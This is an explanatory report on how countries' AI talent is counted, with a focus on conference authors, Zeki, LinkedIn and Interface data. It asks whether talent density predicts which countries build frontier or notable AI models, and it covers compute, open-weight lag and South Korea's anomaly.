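# AI talent and national capability: universities, defence research and which countries can build frontier models

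## What a frontier model takes and which countries build them

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model at or very near the highest capability available at the time. Most are large language models, which answer questions, write text and computer code, and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable ones. Several smaller countries have more AI researchers per head than the United States but have built none. Trained people are evidently not enough, because building a frontier model also takes several other inputs, some of them harder to get than researchers.

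### How developers make a frontier model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training sets these numbers in two main phases. In the first, pre-training, the network processes a very large and general collection of text, often with images as well, in small pieces called tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At each step the network predicts the next token, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make later predictions slightly better. The resulting model has a great deal of general knowledge but follows instructions poorly.

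Post-training turns this base model into something people can use. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, names two of the main techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning works well for mathematics and programming because a computer can often check the answer.

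Much of the research happens before the final run begins. A large pre-training run can occupy thousands of chips for months, and few developers can afford to repeat one if a design choice turns out badly. Researchers therefore test their choices first on smaller models and shorter runs. The leading laboratories publish little about these trials, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, has described its own. For its Olmo 3 models, the institute's researchers removed duplicate texts, selected the remainder for quality and chose different material for different stages of training. They tested mixtures of data, revised them based on the results and tested again. This work requires chips as well as skilled people, so a shortage of computing power holds back research as well as training.

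### The inputs

Researchers and engineers design the model, run the experiments and keep the training software working across thousands of chips. The model learns from data, and training, testing and running it takes computing power, known as compute. The chips need energy to run and to stay cool. All of this takes money, most of which is needed years before the model brings in any revenue.

A worked example gives a sense of the quantities. The research group Epoch AI maintains a database of AI models, and its guide to the entries, Epoch AI's *Records*, uses Llama 2 70B, which the American company Meta released in July 2023 with unusually full documentation. The model has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the run needed about

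6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ operations.

Meta also reported 1,720,320 hours of chip time, from which Epoch AI derives a similar figure of 7.7 × 10²³. The chip time equals 196 years of work for one chip, or about ten weeks for a thousand. Epoch AI estimates the cost at $1.1 million in 2023 dollars, which includes energy and a share of the chips' purchase price but not salaries or earlier experiments.

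Frontier training runs are now much larger than this example. The hardware for Llama 2 70B drew about 0.8 megawatts, while the largest runs in the AI Index, such as the one for xAI's Grok 3, drew more than 100 megawatts, according to the Index's chapter *Research and Development* (Stanford HAI, 2026). Leading models now train on tens of trillions of tokens, some for more than 100 days. More exact figures are hard to find because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models.

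Some of these inputs are concentrated in a few places. By the end of 2025 the world's stock of AI chips was equivalent to about 17.1 million H100s, a standard chip from the American company Nvidia, and it had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so even American developers depend on a foreign supplier. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, though this count isn't adjusted for their size. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones. Stanford HAI cautions that the Chinese figure probably understates spending there, since state-backed funds also invest.

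A company can have the people to build a very strong model and still run short of compute. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, unveiled its Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because demand exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). Moonshot planned to publish the model's parameters by the end of July, which would let other organisations run Kimi K3 on their own chips.

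Skill can make up for some missing compute, but how much is open to dispute. Stanford HAI describes an Olmo model with 32 billion parameters as comparable on several benchmarks to Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many, and credits careful data selection. But in the accompanying chart of results on a mathematics competition, Olmo 3 scores 78%, while Grok 4 and three other large commercial models all score above 91%. The smaller model does remarkably well for its size, but it is not a frontier model.

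### The leading developers in December 2026

The strongest publicly available models come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their order depends on the test. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine evaluations of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one index. On 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57, and the two companies held the top five places. Google's Gemini 4 Argon followed with 50. Anthropic and OpenAI both released newer models in November, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

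Users rank the same companies differently. On the website Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly chart of large models from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home), covers the Arena ranking for 16 to 22 November. Google held the first three places, Meta's Muse Wonder came fourth and Claude Fable 5.2 seventh. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3, was 22nd, with 1,488 points to the leader's 1,527. That gap is small. Under the standard Elo formula, voters would prefer the leader in about 56 of 100 direct comparisons. But Arena votes measure what people like, and people may not notice a difference in ability that shows up only on hard problems.

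China's position is clearest among open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes a timeline of important releases. All four entries for 2023 come from Meta and the French company Mistral. Of the ten entries since January 2025, nine are Chinese and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss.

Estimates of how far these models trail the best closed ones range from about three to seven months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match earlier scores at the proprietary frontier. On 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the American model Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own capability index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months, based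 on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity skills, where the best open-weight model is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

The choice of test accounts for part of the spread. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Artificial Analysis saw a similar effect in October, when it moved to a new version of its index that gives private or held-out material 60% of the weight. The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. This may be because developers can tune models to public questions, or because those questions end up in the training data. It is probably not the only reason, because Artificial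 Analysis also changed the subject matter, and Kimi K3.1 Pro does especially badly on a new set of scientific tasks (34%, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra). However, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every American rival on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the index's two coding tests.

Whether China builds frontier models therefore depends on what counts as "very near". In April 2026 Stanford HAI judged that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March. The October index gives a wider gap. Chinese developers fit the description of fast followers, which stay a fairly steady time behind the frontier, and they are closer to it than any others outside the United States.

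### Notable models by country

Rankings of the best models leave out countries whose models fall just short. Stanford HAI publishes a broader yearly count of what Epoch AI calls notable models. In 2025 the United States produced 59, China 35 and South Korea 8. Canada, France, Hong Kong, Singapore and the United Kingdom had one each.

These numbers are uncertain because they depend on when Epoch AI's database was copied. They come from a copy dated 22 April 2026. Stanford HAI's first release of the chapter used a copy from 12 February and gave 50 for the United States, 30 for China and 5 for South Korea, with no entry for Singapore. Epoch AI keeps adding models after the year ends, but additions alone cannot easily explain the change, because the worldwide total rose by only seven, from 95 to 102, while the countries in the chart gained 18 credits. Someone probably also revised the countries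 assigned to models already in the database.

Stanford HAI says it credits a model to a country if at least one author is at an institution there, so a model with authors in several countries counts once for each. The eight country totals add up to 107 for 102 models, which means at least five credits are duplicates. Epoch AI's own database instead records the country of the organisation that developed the model, and Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025) uses the authors' primary organisation. In practice, the AI Index also seems to mostly follow organisations, because it credits the United Kingdom with only one model. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and Google had 14 notable models in 2025, so the British total would surely be higher if one London author were enough.

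A notable model need not be a frontier model, or even a general-purpose one. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, which sets out the criteria, requires a model to meet any one of these:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date if that is higher;
- more than a million monthly users;
- the best performance of its time on a recognised test;
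- historical significance;
- comparable importance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

Of the 3,731 models in its database, Epoch AI marks 1,128 as notable and only 138 as frontier models. A weather-forecasting model can be notable, as GraphCast was for outperforming rival forecasting systems. Epoch AI defines frontier models by training compute, regardless of what they can do. In the guide to its records, a frontier model is one that ranked among the top five by training compute on its release date, while the overview page, *Data on AI Models* (2025), uses the top ten.

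Counting notable models also favours developers that release many of them. OpenAI had 20 in 2025 and Anthropic had 7, though their scores were nearly equal a year later. South Korea had eight, half of them from the research arm of the electronics group LG, which put it clearly ahead of France or Canada in output but not at the frontier. Every model that Artificial Analysis named among the leaders in October was American or Chinese. The count is best read as a list of the few countries with at least some capacity to build significant models.

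### Many researchers, few models

Most of the countries with the most AI researchers per inhabitant produced no notable model in 2025. In a dataset that leaves out China, seven countries have more AI authors and inventors per inhabitant than the United States, with Switzerland and Singapore at the top. Of the seven, Singapore and Canada produced one notable model each in 2025. Switzerland, Sweden, Finland, the Netherlands and Denmark produced none, since all of Europe's notable models came from Britain and France. Population explains only part of this, because a small country with many researchers per head may still have few in total. Germany has the third-largest number of AI authors and inventors in the dataset, after the United States and India, and it produced no notable model in 2025 either.

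Trained people can become national capability through universities, defence programmes and large companies. Universities teach researchers and publish discoveries that firms at home can build on, but firms abroad can also use the discoveries and hire the graduates. Defence ministries pay for research that private investors consider too risky, and some armed forces teach young people technical skills that they later take into civilian companies, but the knowledge may stay secret or end up in products that have little to do with general-purpose models. Large companies give researchers chips, data and capital on a scale that universities rarely reach, and industry alone produced 93 of the 102 notable models of 2025. Few countries have companies of that size, and researchers who join foreign ones add to another country's capability.

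## How AI talent is counted by country, and why the rankings disagree

Switzerland has the most AI researchers per inhabitant in one widely quoted ranking, Israel comes first in another and Singapore in a third. None of the three covers China, which leads the best-known count of conference authors. The compilers all say they measure AI talent, but they start from different lists of people and divide by different populations.

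A country's talent headcount is the number of people working there who meet some definition of an AI researcher or developer. Its talent density is that number divided by its population or workforce:

talent density = people who meet the definition ÷ population (or workforce)

A country's rate of AI talent depends on both who counts as talent and which population they are measured against. In 2025 the United States had 65 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants by one count, while 880 of every 100,000 American LinkedIn members qualified as AI talent.

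### Authors of conference papers

The longest series follows researchers with papers at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most selective in the field. The think tank MacroPolo started it with the 2019 conference, when American institutions employed nearly 60% of these researchers and Chinese institutions 10.6% (MacroPolo, 2020). In 2022 the United States still led, by 46% to 27%. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China continued the series in September 2026 with a Carnegie Endowment report. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* found that 41% of authors at the 2025 conference worked in China and 34% in the United States.

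The shares count authors by where they work now, regardless of where they took their first degrees. Carnegie says it kept the rules in MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. Under these rules, an employee of the Chinese company Tencent who works in the United States counts under the United States, and MacroPolo records the company's Chinese headquarters separately. If an author lists several employers, MacroPolo uses the email address on the paper to choose between them. The sample includes graduate students, and the figures for China include Hong Kong. At another large AI conference in 2026, Hong Kong had 7.7% of the papers, and China's share passes half only if those papers are included, as readers pointed out in The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026).

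Carnegie's sample is more than ten times the size of MacroPolo's last one. For the 2022 conference MacroPolo drew 186 papers at random, looked up all 867 authors on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources, and reported a margin of error of 7 percentage points. The usual formula for a share near one half gives this figure if each paper counts as a single observation:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 186) ≈ 0.07

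That is cautious but sensible, since people who write a paper together often work in the same country. NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025, and Carnegie covered more than 10,000 of those authors. The formula gives a margin of error of about 1 percentage point for a random sample of that size. China's share rose by 14 points between the two editions and the American share fell by 12, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the reversal.

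A large sample can still mislead if it leaves out researchers from some countries more than others. Carnegie took its career histories from OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions, where researchers enter their own details. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that Carnegie used AI coding tools to process the data, with human checks, and traced more than 10,000 people with full histories. If Carnegie selected people because their histories were complete, the sample isn't random. If authors in China were 20% more likely than authors elsewhere to have filled in a complete history, the true shares of China and the US would be almost equal, each between 36% and 37%.

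Carnegie and MacroPolo may also have used different units of counting. Carnegie's totals work out at 4.4 authors per paper, whereas The Economist found almost 4,000 authors in its own random sample of 600 papers from the same conference, or more than six per paper. Carnegie's 25,677 is therefore probably a count of distinct people. MacroPolo sampled papers, so a researcher with five papers was about five times as likely to appear as a researcher with one. It is hard to say which country this favoured.

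The Economist's figures are a useful check because its journalists applied MacroPolo's older method. They found that about 37% of the researchers worked in Chinese organisations and 32% in American ones. The magazine also published a count by country, with 2,152 in China and 1,810 in the United States. The full count adds up to 5,763, so it appears to cover one lead author for nearly every paper. China's lead among NeurIPS authors in 2025 therefore looks real, though it may be nearer 5 points than 7, and I would not rely on the exact size of the change since 2022.

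NeurIPS has also grown, from 1,428 accepted papers in 2019 to about four times as many in 2025. Submissions rose from 6,614 to 21,575 over the same period, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. (It counts 5,290 acceptances for 2025, fewer than Carnegie does, perhaps because Carnegie includes the conference's smaller tracks.) NeurIPS still rejects about three in four papers, but the pool is far larger, and some of China's rise must come from researchers who would not have submitted a paper in 2019. Carnegie calls the authors the "Navy Seals" of the field, but a group of more than 25,000 people is less elite than that suggests.

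Rankings of institutions are less stable than those of countries. Peking University comes first in Carnegie's list. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) used all the accepted papers instead of a sample, and in data from its authors' project, AI World, Tsinghua University comes first, Google second and Peking University third. One possible reason is how each project divides credit for a joint paper. MacroPolo splits one point equally among the authors, so a university with two of ten authors gets a fifth of a point. A project that gave every participating institution a full point would favour those with many collaborators.

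The conference count probably overstates China's ability to build frontier models. The Economist says that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and that Chinese companies which release open models may also be more willing to publish research. Many of the best American researchers work in laboratories that publish little. Researchers who move from universities to large technology companies tend to have published more than colleagues who took academic posts, but to lose that lead after the move. Low publication by company laboratories should also reduce the British figure, because much of Google DeepMind's staff works in London. In every country, the count misses engineers who never write a paper but may be essential to a frontier model, such as those who keep a training run going across thousands of chips.

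### Authors and inventors

Zeki Data, a British company whose figures Stanford HAI used in the AI Index, ranks countries by "top AI authors and inventors" per 100,000 inhabitants. In 2025 Switzerland ranked first with 110.5, and Singapore had 109.5. Sweden, Finland, the Netherlands and Canada had between 76 and 81. The United States had 64.8, Germany 58.1, Israel 52.0, the United Kingdom 49.6 and France 27.5.

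Zeki counts people who have produced something new in AI by contributing to research, data repositories or new models. This is broader than a conference count because it can include people who have released software or data but written no NeurIPS paper. It is also less selective than the word "top" implies. Zeki counts 220,520 such people in the United States, of whom 42% hold a doctorate, and 50,460 in India, of whom 19% do. Stanford HAI's densities depend on Zeki's threshold for inclusion, which appears to change. Zeki Research (2024) described a dataset of 140,000 top AI scientists and engineers. A year later, Zeki Data's *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent* (2025) referred to the top 800,000. The AI Index uses 658,000, all outside China. The number of top AI scientists and engineers could not have grown almost sixfold in a year, so most of the difference must come from the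 definition or the coverage.

The rankings do not include even all of the 658,000. The headcounts for the 21 countries in the AI Index add up to about 523,000. The other 135,000 may work in other countries, or may have been active only in earlier years, since the data go back to 2010.

Zeki places people by the location of their latest recorded job. Many professionals update their profiles late, so Zeki carries the last known country forward until new information appears, as Stanford HAI explains in the appendix to the AI Index. This smooths the series, but it also keeps counting emigrants in the country they left. For a while, the figures therefore overstate talent in countries that are losing researchers and understate it in countries that are gaining them. People who have retired or changed occupation may also stay in the count.

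The dataset covers companies and academic institutions, and Zeki relies on material that people and employers have published. Staff of defence laboratories and secretive companies are therefore probably badly under-represented. This lowers the American figure and may lower Israel's by a larger proportion, because its armed forces employ many technical specialists.

The largest gap in this dataset is China, which Zeki leaves out. The AI Index says in its chapter highlights that the United States is "still home to more AI talent than any other country", but Zeki's data support that only for the countries covered. Digital Science, a data firm quoted by The Economist, counts more active AI researchers in China than in the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe combined, though fewer per head than in the West. Students make up 47% of the Chinese group and about 30% of the Western one, so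 China's lead among experienced researchers must be smaller than its overall lead.

### Skills on LinkedIn

The economy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses LinkedIn figures, which are based on what members write about themselves. Israel ranks first in 2025, with 2.10% of members counted as AI talent, ahead of Singapore (1.82%), Luxembourg (1.60%), Ireland (1.31%) and Switzerland (1.25%). The United States, at 0.88%, isn't among the top 15. Mainland China isn't in the sample.

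LinkedIn counts a member as AI talent if they have added at least two "AI engineering" skills to their profile or have ever held an AI job. Some of these skills are technical, such as deep learning or computer vision, but others are not. According to *The AI Workforce*, an OECD article, the AI engineering skills whose addition to profiles grew fastest in 2024 included "Custom GPTs", "AI Productivity" and "AI Strategy". The definition therefore includes a manager who lists the last two but has never trained a model. It also includes a former machine learning engineer who no longer works in AI.

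LinkedIn has also widened its definition of AI talent. *LinkedIn data*, an earlier OECD methodological note, counts only people in AI jobs, so having AI skills alone doesn't qualify someone. Figures from before and after the change aren't comparable unless LinkedIn has recalculated the older ones. Even with a fixed definition, part of the growth comes from people rewriting their profiles as employers place more value on AI skills.

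Headcounts from LinkedIn can be several times larger than counts of researchers. The property company CBRE puts the AI-skilled workforce of the United States and Canada at 751,000 in June 2026, up 45% in a year. The State of AI notes that this figure comes from profiles in which members reported their own occupations and skills. Zeki counts 252,000 AI authors and inventors in the same two countries.

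The denominator causes a different problem. LinkedIn divides by its own members in each country, who are only part of the workforce. AI specialists will make up a larger share of members where mainly graduates and office workers have profiles than where drivers and shop assistants have them too. In India, AI specialists make up 1.01% of members, a higher share than in the United States, but LinkedIn covers less than 40% of the Indian workforce. That is too little for the OECD's normal rule, but according to its note, it made an exception because of India's economic importance. The 1.01% therefore doesn't show that AI specialists are more common in the Indian population than in the American one.

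LinkedIn's measure may be a reasonable guide to how many people in a country can use or adapt AI models in a business. But it overcounts the people who could help build them, probably most in countries where few people are on LinkedIn or where a large industry sells AI services.

### Job profiles sorted into tiers

The European think tank interface has tried to separate these groups. For Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), its researchers used public professional profiles from Revelio Labs, a company that collects data on 616 million workers. They identified about 1.6 million people as the AI workforce in September 2025 and divided them into three tiers:

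- Tier 0 contains people in non-technical jobs in the AI industry, and people elsewhere who show an interest in AI.
- Tier 1 contains software developers and data scientists who may use simpler machine learning methods but don't build advanced systems.
- Tier 2 contains researchers and engineers who develop, apply or study deep learning, the family of methods behind today's large models.

Singapore leads the overall ranking, with 6.94 AI professionals per 1,000 inhabitants. Ireland has 4.19, Switzerland 3.25, Luxembourg 3.18 and Israel 3.10. These figures include all three tiers, and only a minority of the people counted are in Tier 2. In San Francisco the total is 23.86 per 1,000, of which Tier 2 accounts for 3.34, or about one in seven of the people counted. Germany has just over 17,000 people in Tier 2, more than 75,000 in Tier 1 and nearly 25,000 in Tier 0.

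Zeki counts 48,520 AI authors and inventors in Germany, while interface counts roughly 17,000 people in its Tier 2 and 117,000 across its three tiers. Each number is a defensible count of Germany's AI researchers for some purpose.

The tiers bring the count closer to people who could work on a frontier model, but sorting people into them introduces errors. Interface sorted the profiles with a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, which agreed with human judgement on 80% of a test set of 100 profiles. With so few test cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 72% to 88%. Interface considers national totals more reliable than individual classifications because errors partly cancel, but they don't cancel fully when one tier is much smaller than the others. If 150 of 1,000 profiles belong in Tier 2, and the model misplaces a fifth of all profiles and spreads its mistakes evenly, it will miss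 30 real members of Tier 2 and wrongly add 85 people from the other tiers, for a total of 205. Comparisons between countries would still hold if the errors were similar everywhere, but the published test doesn't establish that.

Tier 2 itself covers a wide range of people, from those who apply an existing image-recognition model in a factory to those who design new language models. Interface also notes that the source may under-represent people who work on AI chips, and that countries with strong data protection may have fewer public profiles. Having fewer profiles would lower the German figures.

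Interface also left China out of its list of 84 countries, because few Chinese professionals use the platforms from which Revelio takes its data. It cites other research that puts the technology workforces of cities such as Beijing and Shanghai above 500,000 people. Three of the four sources therefore omit China, the only country besides the United States that builds models near the frontier.

### Why Israel comes both first and eleventh

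Israel's ranking depends on the source more than most countries' rankings do. The table also shows conference authors per capita, which is The Economist's count of lead authors divided by the population implied in the AI Index.

| Measure, 2025 | Israel | Singapore | Switzerland | United States | Israel's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI talent on LinkedIn, % of members | 2.10 | 1.82 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 1st |
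| NeurIPS lead authors per million inhabitants | 7.6 | 26.0 | 14.3 | 5.3 | 3rd |
| Interface, all tiers, per 1,000 inhabitants | 3.10 | 6.94 | 3.25 | – | 5th at best |
| Zeki authors and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants | 52.0 | 109.5 | 110.5 | 64.8 | 11th |

Comparing Israel with Switzerland isolates the effect of who is counted, because interface and Zeki both divide by inhabitants. By interface's count the two countries are nearly level, at 3.10 and 3.25 per 1,000, but by Zeki's, Switzerland has more than twice Israel's density. Israel has about six people in interface's tiers for each author or inventor in Zeki's count, and Switzerland has about three. This is probably because more of Israel's AI specialists develop products or work with data, while Switzerland has an unusually large number who publish. Secrecy in the defence sector may account for some of the gap, but only if the people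 missing from Zeki's data still have profiles in Revelio's.

LinkedIn puts Israel's density of AI talent at 2.4 times that of the United States, while Zeki puts it at 0.8 times. LinkedIn counts people by the skills they list on their profiles and divides by its membership, whereas Zeki counts them by published output and divides by population. How much each difference contributes to the disagreement depends on what share of people in each country have LinkedIn profiles. If, hypothetically, a third of Israelis and two thirds of Americans were members, LinkedIn's AI talent would make up 0.70% of all Israelis and 0.59% of all Americans, reducing Israel's lead to about a fifth.

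Israel also has a young population for a rich country, and children count as inhabitants but not as workers. Israel would therefore compare better with other rich countries on a density per worker than it does on Zeki's density per inhabitant.

Israel's first place is correct for the share of LinkedIn members who say they have AI skills or have held an AI job, but it is weak evidence about how many people there invent new methods. Zeki's ranking or the conference count is more relevant to that question. On the conference count, Israel is well behind Singapore and Switzerland but ahead of the United States, although 76 lead authors in a single year is a small number from which to rank a country.

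Singapore ranks first or second on every measure in the table, which is more persuasive than any single ranking. But Singapore is a city, and AI specialists cluster in cities everywhere. San Francisco has more than three times Singapore's density of AI specialists by interface's count. If San Francisco were counted as a country, it would rank first in the world and the rest of the United States would rank lower, even if no researchers moved.

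### The few hundred people at the top

People in the industry also use "talent density" to mean the share of a single laboratory's staff who are top researchers. This has little to do with national density. A company that dismisses its weaker researchers raises its own density, but national density does not change if those people find other AI jobs in the same country. A country can also have a laboratory with an exceptional staff and a low density overall, as China almost certainly does. With about 1.4 billion inhabitants, China had roughly 1.5 NeurIPS lead authors per million people in 2025, less than a third of the American figure.

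The staff who matter most to a frontier model are few compared with any national headcount. The Economist identified 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including people in marketing, design and management. The Hoover Institution (2026) found 356 authors on the seven main papers of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Neither figure includes everyone whose work the models needed, but both are far below Zeki's count of more than 220,000 authors and inventors in the United States.

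Groups of this size have little effect on national averages. If all 483 GPT-5 contributors left the United States, and Zeki had counted all of them, American density would fall from 64.8 to 64.7 per 100,000. If they all moved to Israel, the country would gain the team behind one of the leading models of 2025, but its density would rise only from 52.0 to 56.8, moving it from eleventh place to tenth.

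The order of countries can also change when only the top researchers are counted. MacroPolo used authors of NeurIPS oral presentations, a small selection of the conference's papers, as a stand-in for the best 2% of researchers. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (MacroPolo, 2023) looked up all 955 of them for 2022, so its results for this group have no sampling error. It found the United States much further ahead here than among NeurIPS authors in general. An earlier study (MacroPolo, 2019) found that researchers from China made up about a quarter of the wider group at the 2018 conference but only about 9% of those who gave oral presentations. Both results are old, and China has gained a lot of ground since. Carnegie's main findings for 2025 don't single out the top 2%, so its 41% to 34% doesn't measure the balance among the very best.

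There is also no agreed way to identify the best researchers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, drew up three lists of the 100 leading AI researchers in the United States between 2010 and 2021, one ranked by number of papers, one by citations and one by h-index, which combines the two. The lists contained 217 different people, on a scale from 100 if they had matched completely to 300 if they had not overlapped at all. All three measures also depend on publishing, and the companies with the strongest models publish less and less. Zeki Data's *Frontier AI Moneyball Reveals New Generation of Talent* separates 2,000 "Frontier AI" researchers from a comparison group of 30,000 by their expertise, record of innovation, career and reputation. Those 2,000 would amount to about 0.4% of the people counted in the AI Index's density figures.

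A national count also can't show who works with whom. Five hundred excellent researchers in one company can divide the work on a large model and share the company's chips. If they were spread over fifty university departments, the country's talent density would be the same, but each department would have ten of them and its own small computing budget.

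## Whether talent density predicts who builds leading models

Talent density is a poor predictor of which countries build notable AI models. In Zeki's figures, the countries that released one in 2025 have about the same density as those that didn't. The countries that released one tend to have more researchers in total, but that result depends on a few countries and on the threshold used.

### Density, headcount and models in 21 countries

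The table sets Zeki's two talent measures for 2025 beside Stanford HAI's revised count of notable models for the same year. Stanford HAI published headcounts for all 21 countries but densities for only the top fifteen. The six densities marked "≈" come from dividing the headcount by an approximate population. For South Korea:

5,960 ÷ 51.7 million × 100,000 ≈ 11.5

All six are below Italy's 22.4, the lowest density that Stanford HAI published, as they should be.

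| Country | Authors and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants | Headcount | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 110.5 | 9,980 | 0 |
| Singapore | 109.5 | 6,610 | 1 |
| Sweden | 80.6 | 8,520 | 0 |
| Finland | 77.6 | 4,380 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 77.6 | 13,960 | 0 |
| Canada | 76.2 | 31,450 | 1 |
| Denmark | 65.3 | 3,900 | 0 |
| United States | 64.8 | 220,520 | 59 |
| Germany | 58.1 | 48,520 | 0 |
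| Australia | 53.4 | 14,540 | – |
| Israel | 52.0 | 5,190 | – |
| United Kingdom | 49.6 | 34,370 | 1 |
| United Arab Emirates | 28.4 | 3,090 | – |
| France | 27.5 | 18,820 | 1 |
| Italy | 22.4 | 13,230 | 0 |
| Spain | ≈ 19 | 9,170 | 0 |
| South Korea | ≈ 11.5 | 5,960 | 8 |
| Saudi Arabia | ≈ 10 | 3,430 | – |
| Brazil | ≈ 5 | 11,100 | – |
| Japan | ≈ 5 | 6,280 | – |
| India | ≈ 3.5 | 50,460 | – |

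A dash means that the country is missing from Stanford HAI's chart of notable models, which covers only selected areas. For the eight European countries with a dash, zero is reliable, because Europe's total is two and Britain and France account for both. The other seven countries could each have a model that the chart leaves out, and Epoch AI describes the underlying list as non-exhaustive. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) names three Japanese developers, including Preferred Networks, which sells specialised versions of its PLaMo model to banks, hospitals and manufacturers. The calculations below treat a dash as zero.

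The six countries with a notable model have a median talent density of 57 per 100,000, and the other fifteen have a median of 52. The gap in headcount is much wider, with medians of about 25,100 and 9,200.

Comparing the countries in pairs uses more of the data than comparing medians. Matching each of the six builders with each of the fifteen other countries gives 90 pairs. The builder has the higher density in 52 of them, close to the 45 expected by chance, and the larger headcount in 65. If density were unrelated to building models, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 60% of the time. For headcount the figure is about 13%, which is suggestive, but many researchers would not accept it as evidence of a real difference.

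### How much depends on the list of builders

Adding or removing one country from the list of builders can reverse the result for density. Stanford HAI's first edition had no model from Singapore, and without Singapore the builders' median density falls below that of the other countries. Adding one Japanese model to the revised list would have the same effect.

The list also changes a good deal from year to year. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Listed Among 'Notable AI Models'... Regains Pride but Faces Investment Decline* gives the counts for 2024 as Stanford HAI first published them: 40 for the United States, 15 for China, three for France, and one each for Canada, Israel, Saudi Arabia and South Korea. A year later, Israel and Saudi Arabia had dropped off the list, and Britain and Singapore had joined it.

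The result changes again with a lower threshold. Our World in Data lists the countries that have ever produced a large-scale model, meaning one trained with more than 10²³ operations. Training Llama 2 70B took about eight times that many. In January 2026 the list included 14 of Zeki's 21 countries, among them Switzerland, Germany, Israel and Finland. The next table repeats the comparison of medians for each list, using Zeki's 2025 talent figures throughout.

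| Countries that count as builders | Number | Median density: builders / others | Median headcount: builders / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable model in 2025, revised edition | 6 | 57 / 52 | 25,100 / 9,200 |
| Notable model in 2025, first edition | 5 | 50 / 53 | 31,500 / 8,800 |
| Notable model in 2024 | 6 | 40 / 53 | 12,400 / 10,000 |
| Any large-scale model since 2019 | 14 | 53 / 22 | 8,300 / 11,100 |

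Density seems useful only in the last row, where the builders have the lower headcount. This may be because a modest model needs only a few good teams and some money, which many small, rich countries have, while a notable model needs more people. But the result in the last row is also easily changed. An earlier version of the list, from Our World in Data in September 2025, also included India, the Netherlands and Brazil. With those three added, the median densities are 52 and 44, and the builders again have the higher headcount.

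Governments can also influence the counts. South Korea's total rose from five to eight after its science ministry told Stanford HAI that some models were missing and asked for further checks, according to DigitalToday (2026). Other countries may have eligible models that nobody has reported.

### South Korea's missing researchers

South Korea fits least well with any link between talent and models. It ranks 17th of the 21 countries by talent density and 16th by headcount, yet it produced more notable models than any other country in the group except the United States. Zeki's figures imply 1.3 notable models per thousand Korean researchers, about five times the American rate.

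A more likely explanation is that Zeki misses many Korean researchers. According to Stanford HAI, South Korea had 14.3 AI patents granted per 100,000 inhabitants in 2024, the highest rate in the world. That is about 7,400 patents in one year, more than the 5,960 authors and inventors Zeki counts there. The United States had about 15,900 patents, and Zeki counts 220,520 authors and inventors there. Some inventors hold many patents, and countries differ in how readily they grant them, but those factors alone seem unlikely to explain such a large difference between the two countries.

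Conference papers support the same conclusion. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) reproduces The Economist's count of lead authors at NeurIPS 2025, in which South Korea ranks third with 244, just ahead of Britain with 230. For every lead author, Zeki counts 24 people in South Korea, 42 in Singapore, and from 77 (Switzerland) to 231 (Germany) in the other top-ten countries it covers.

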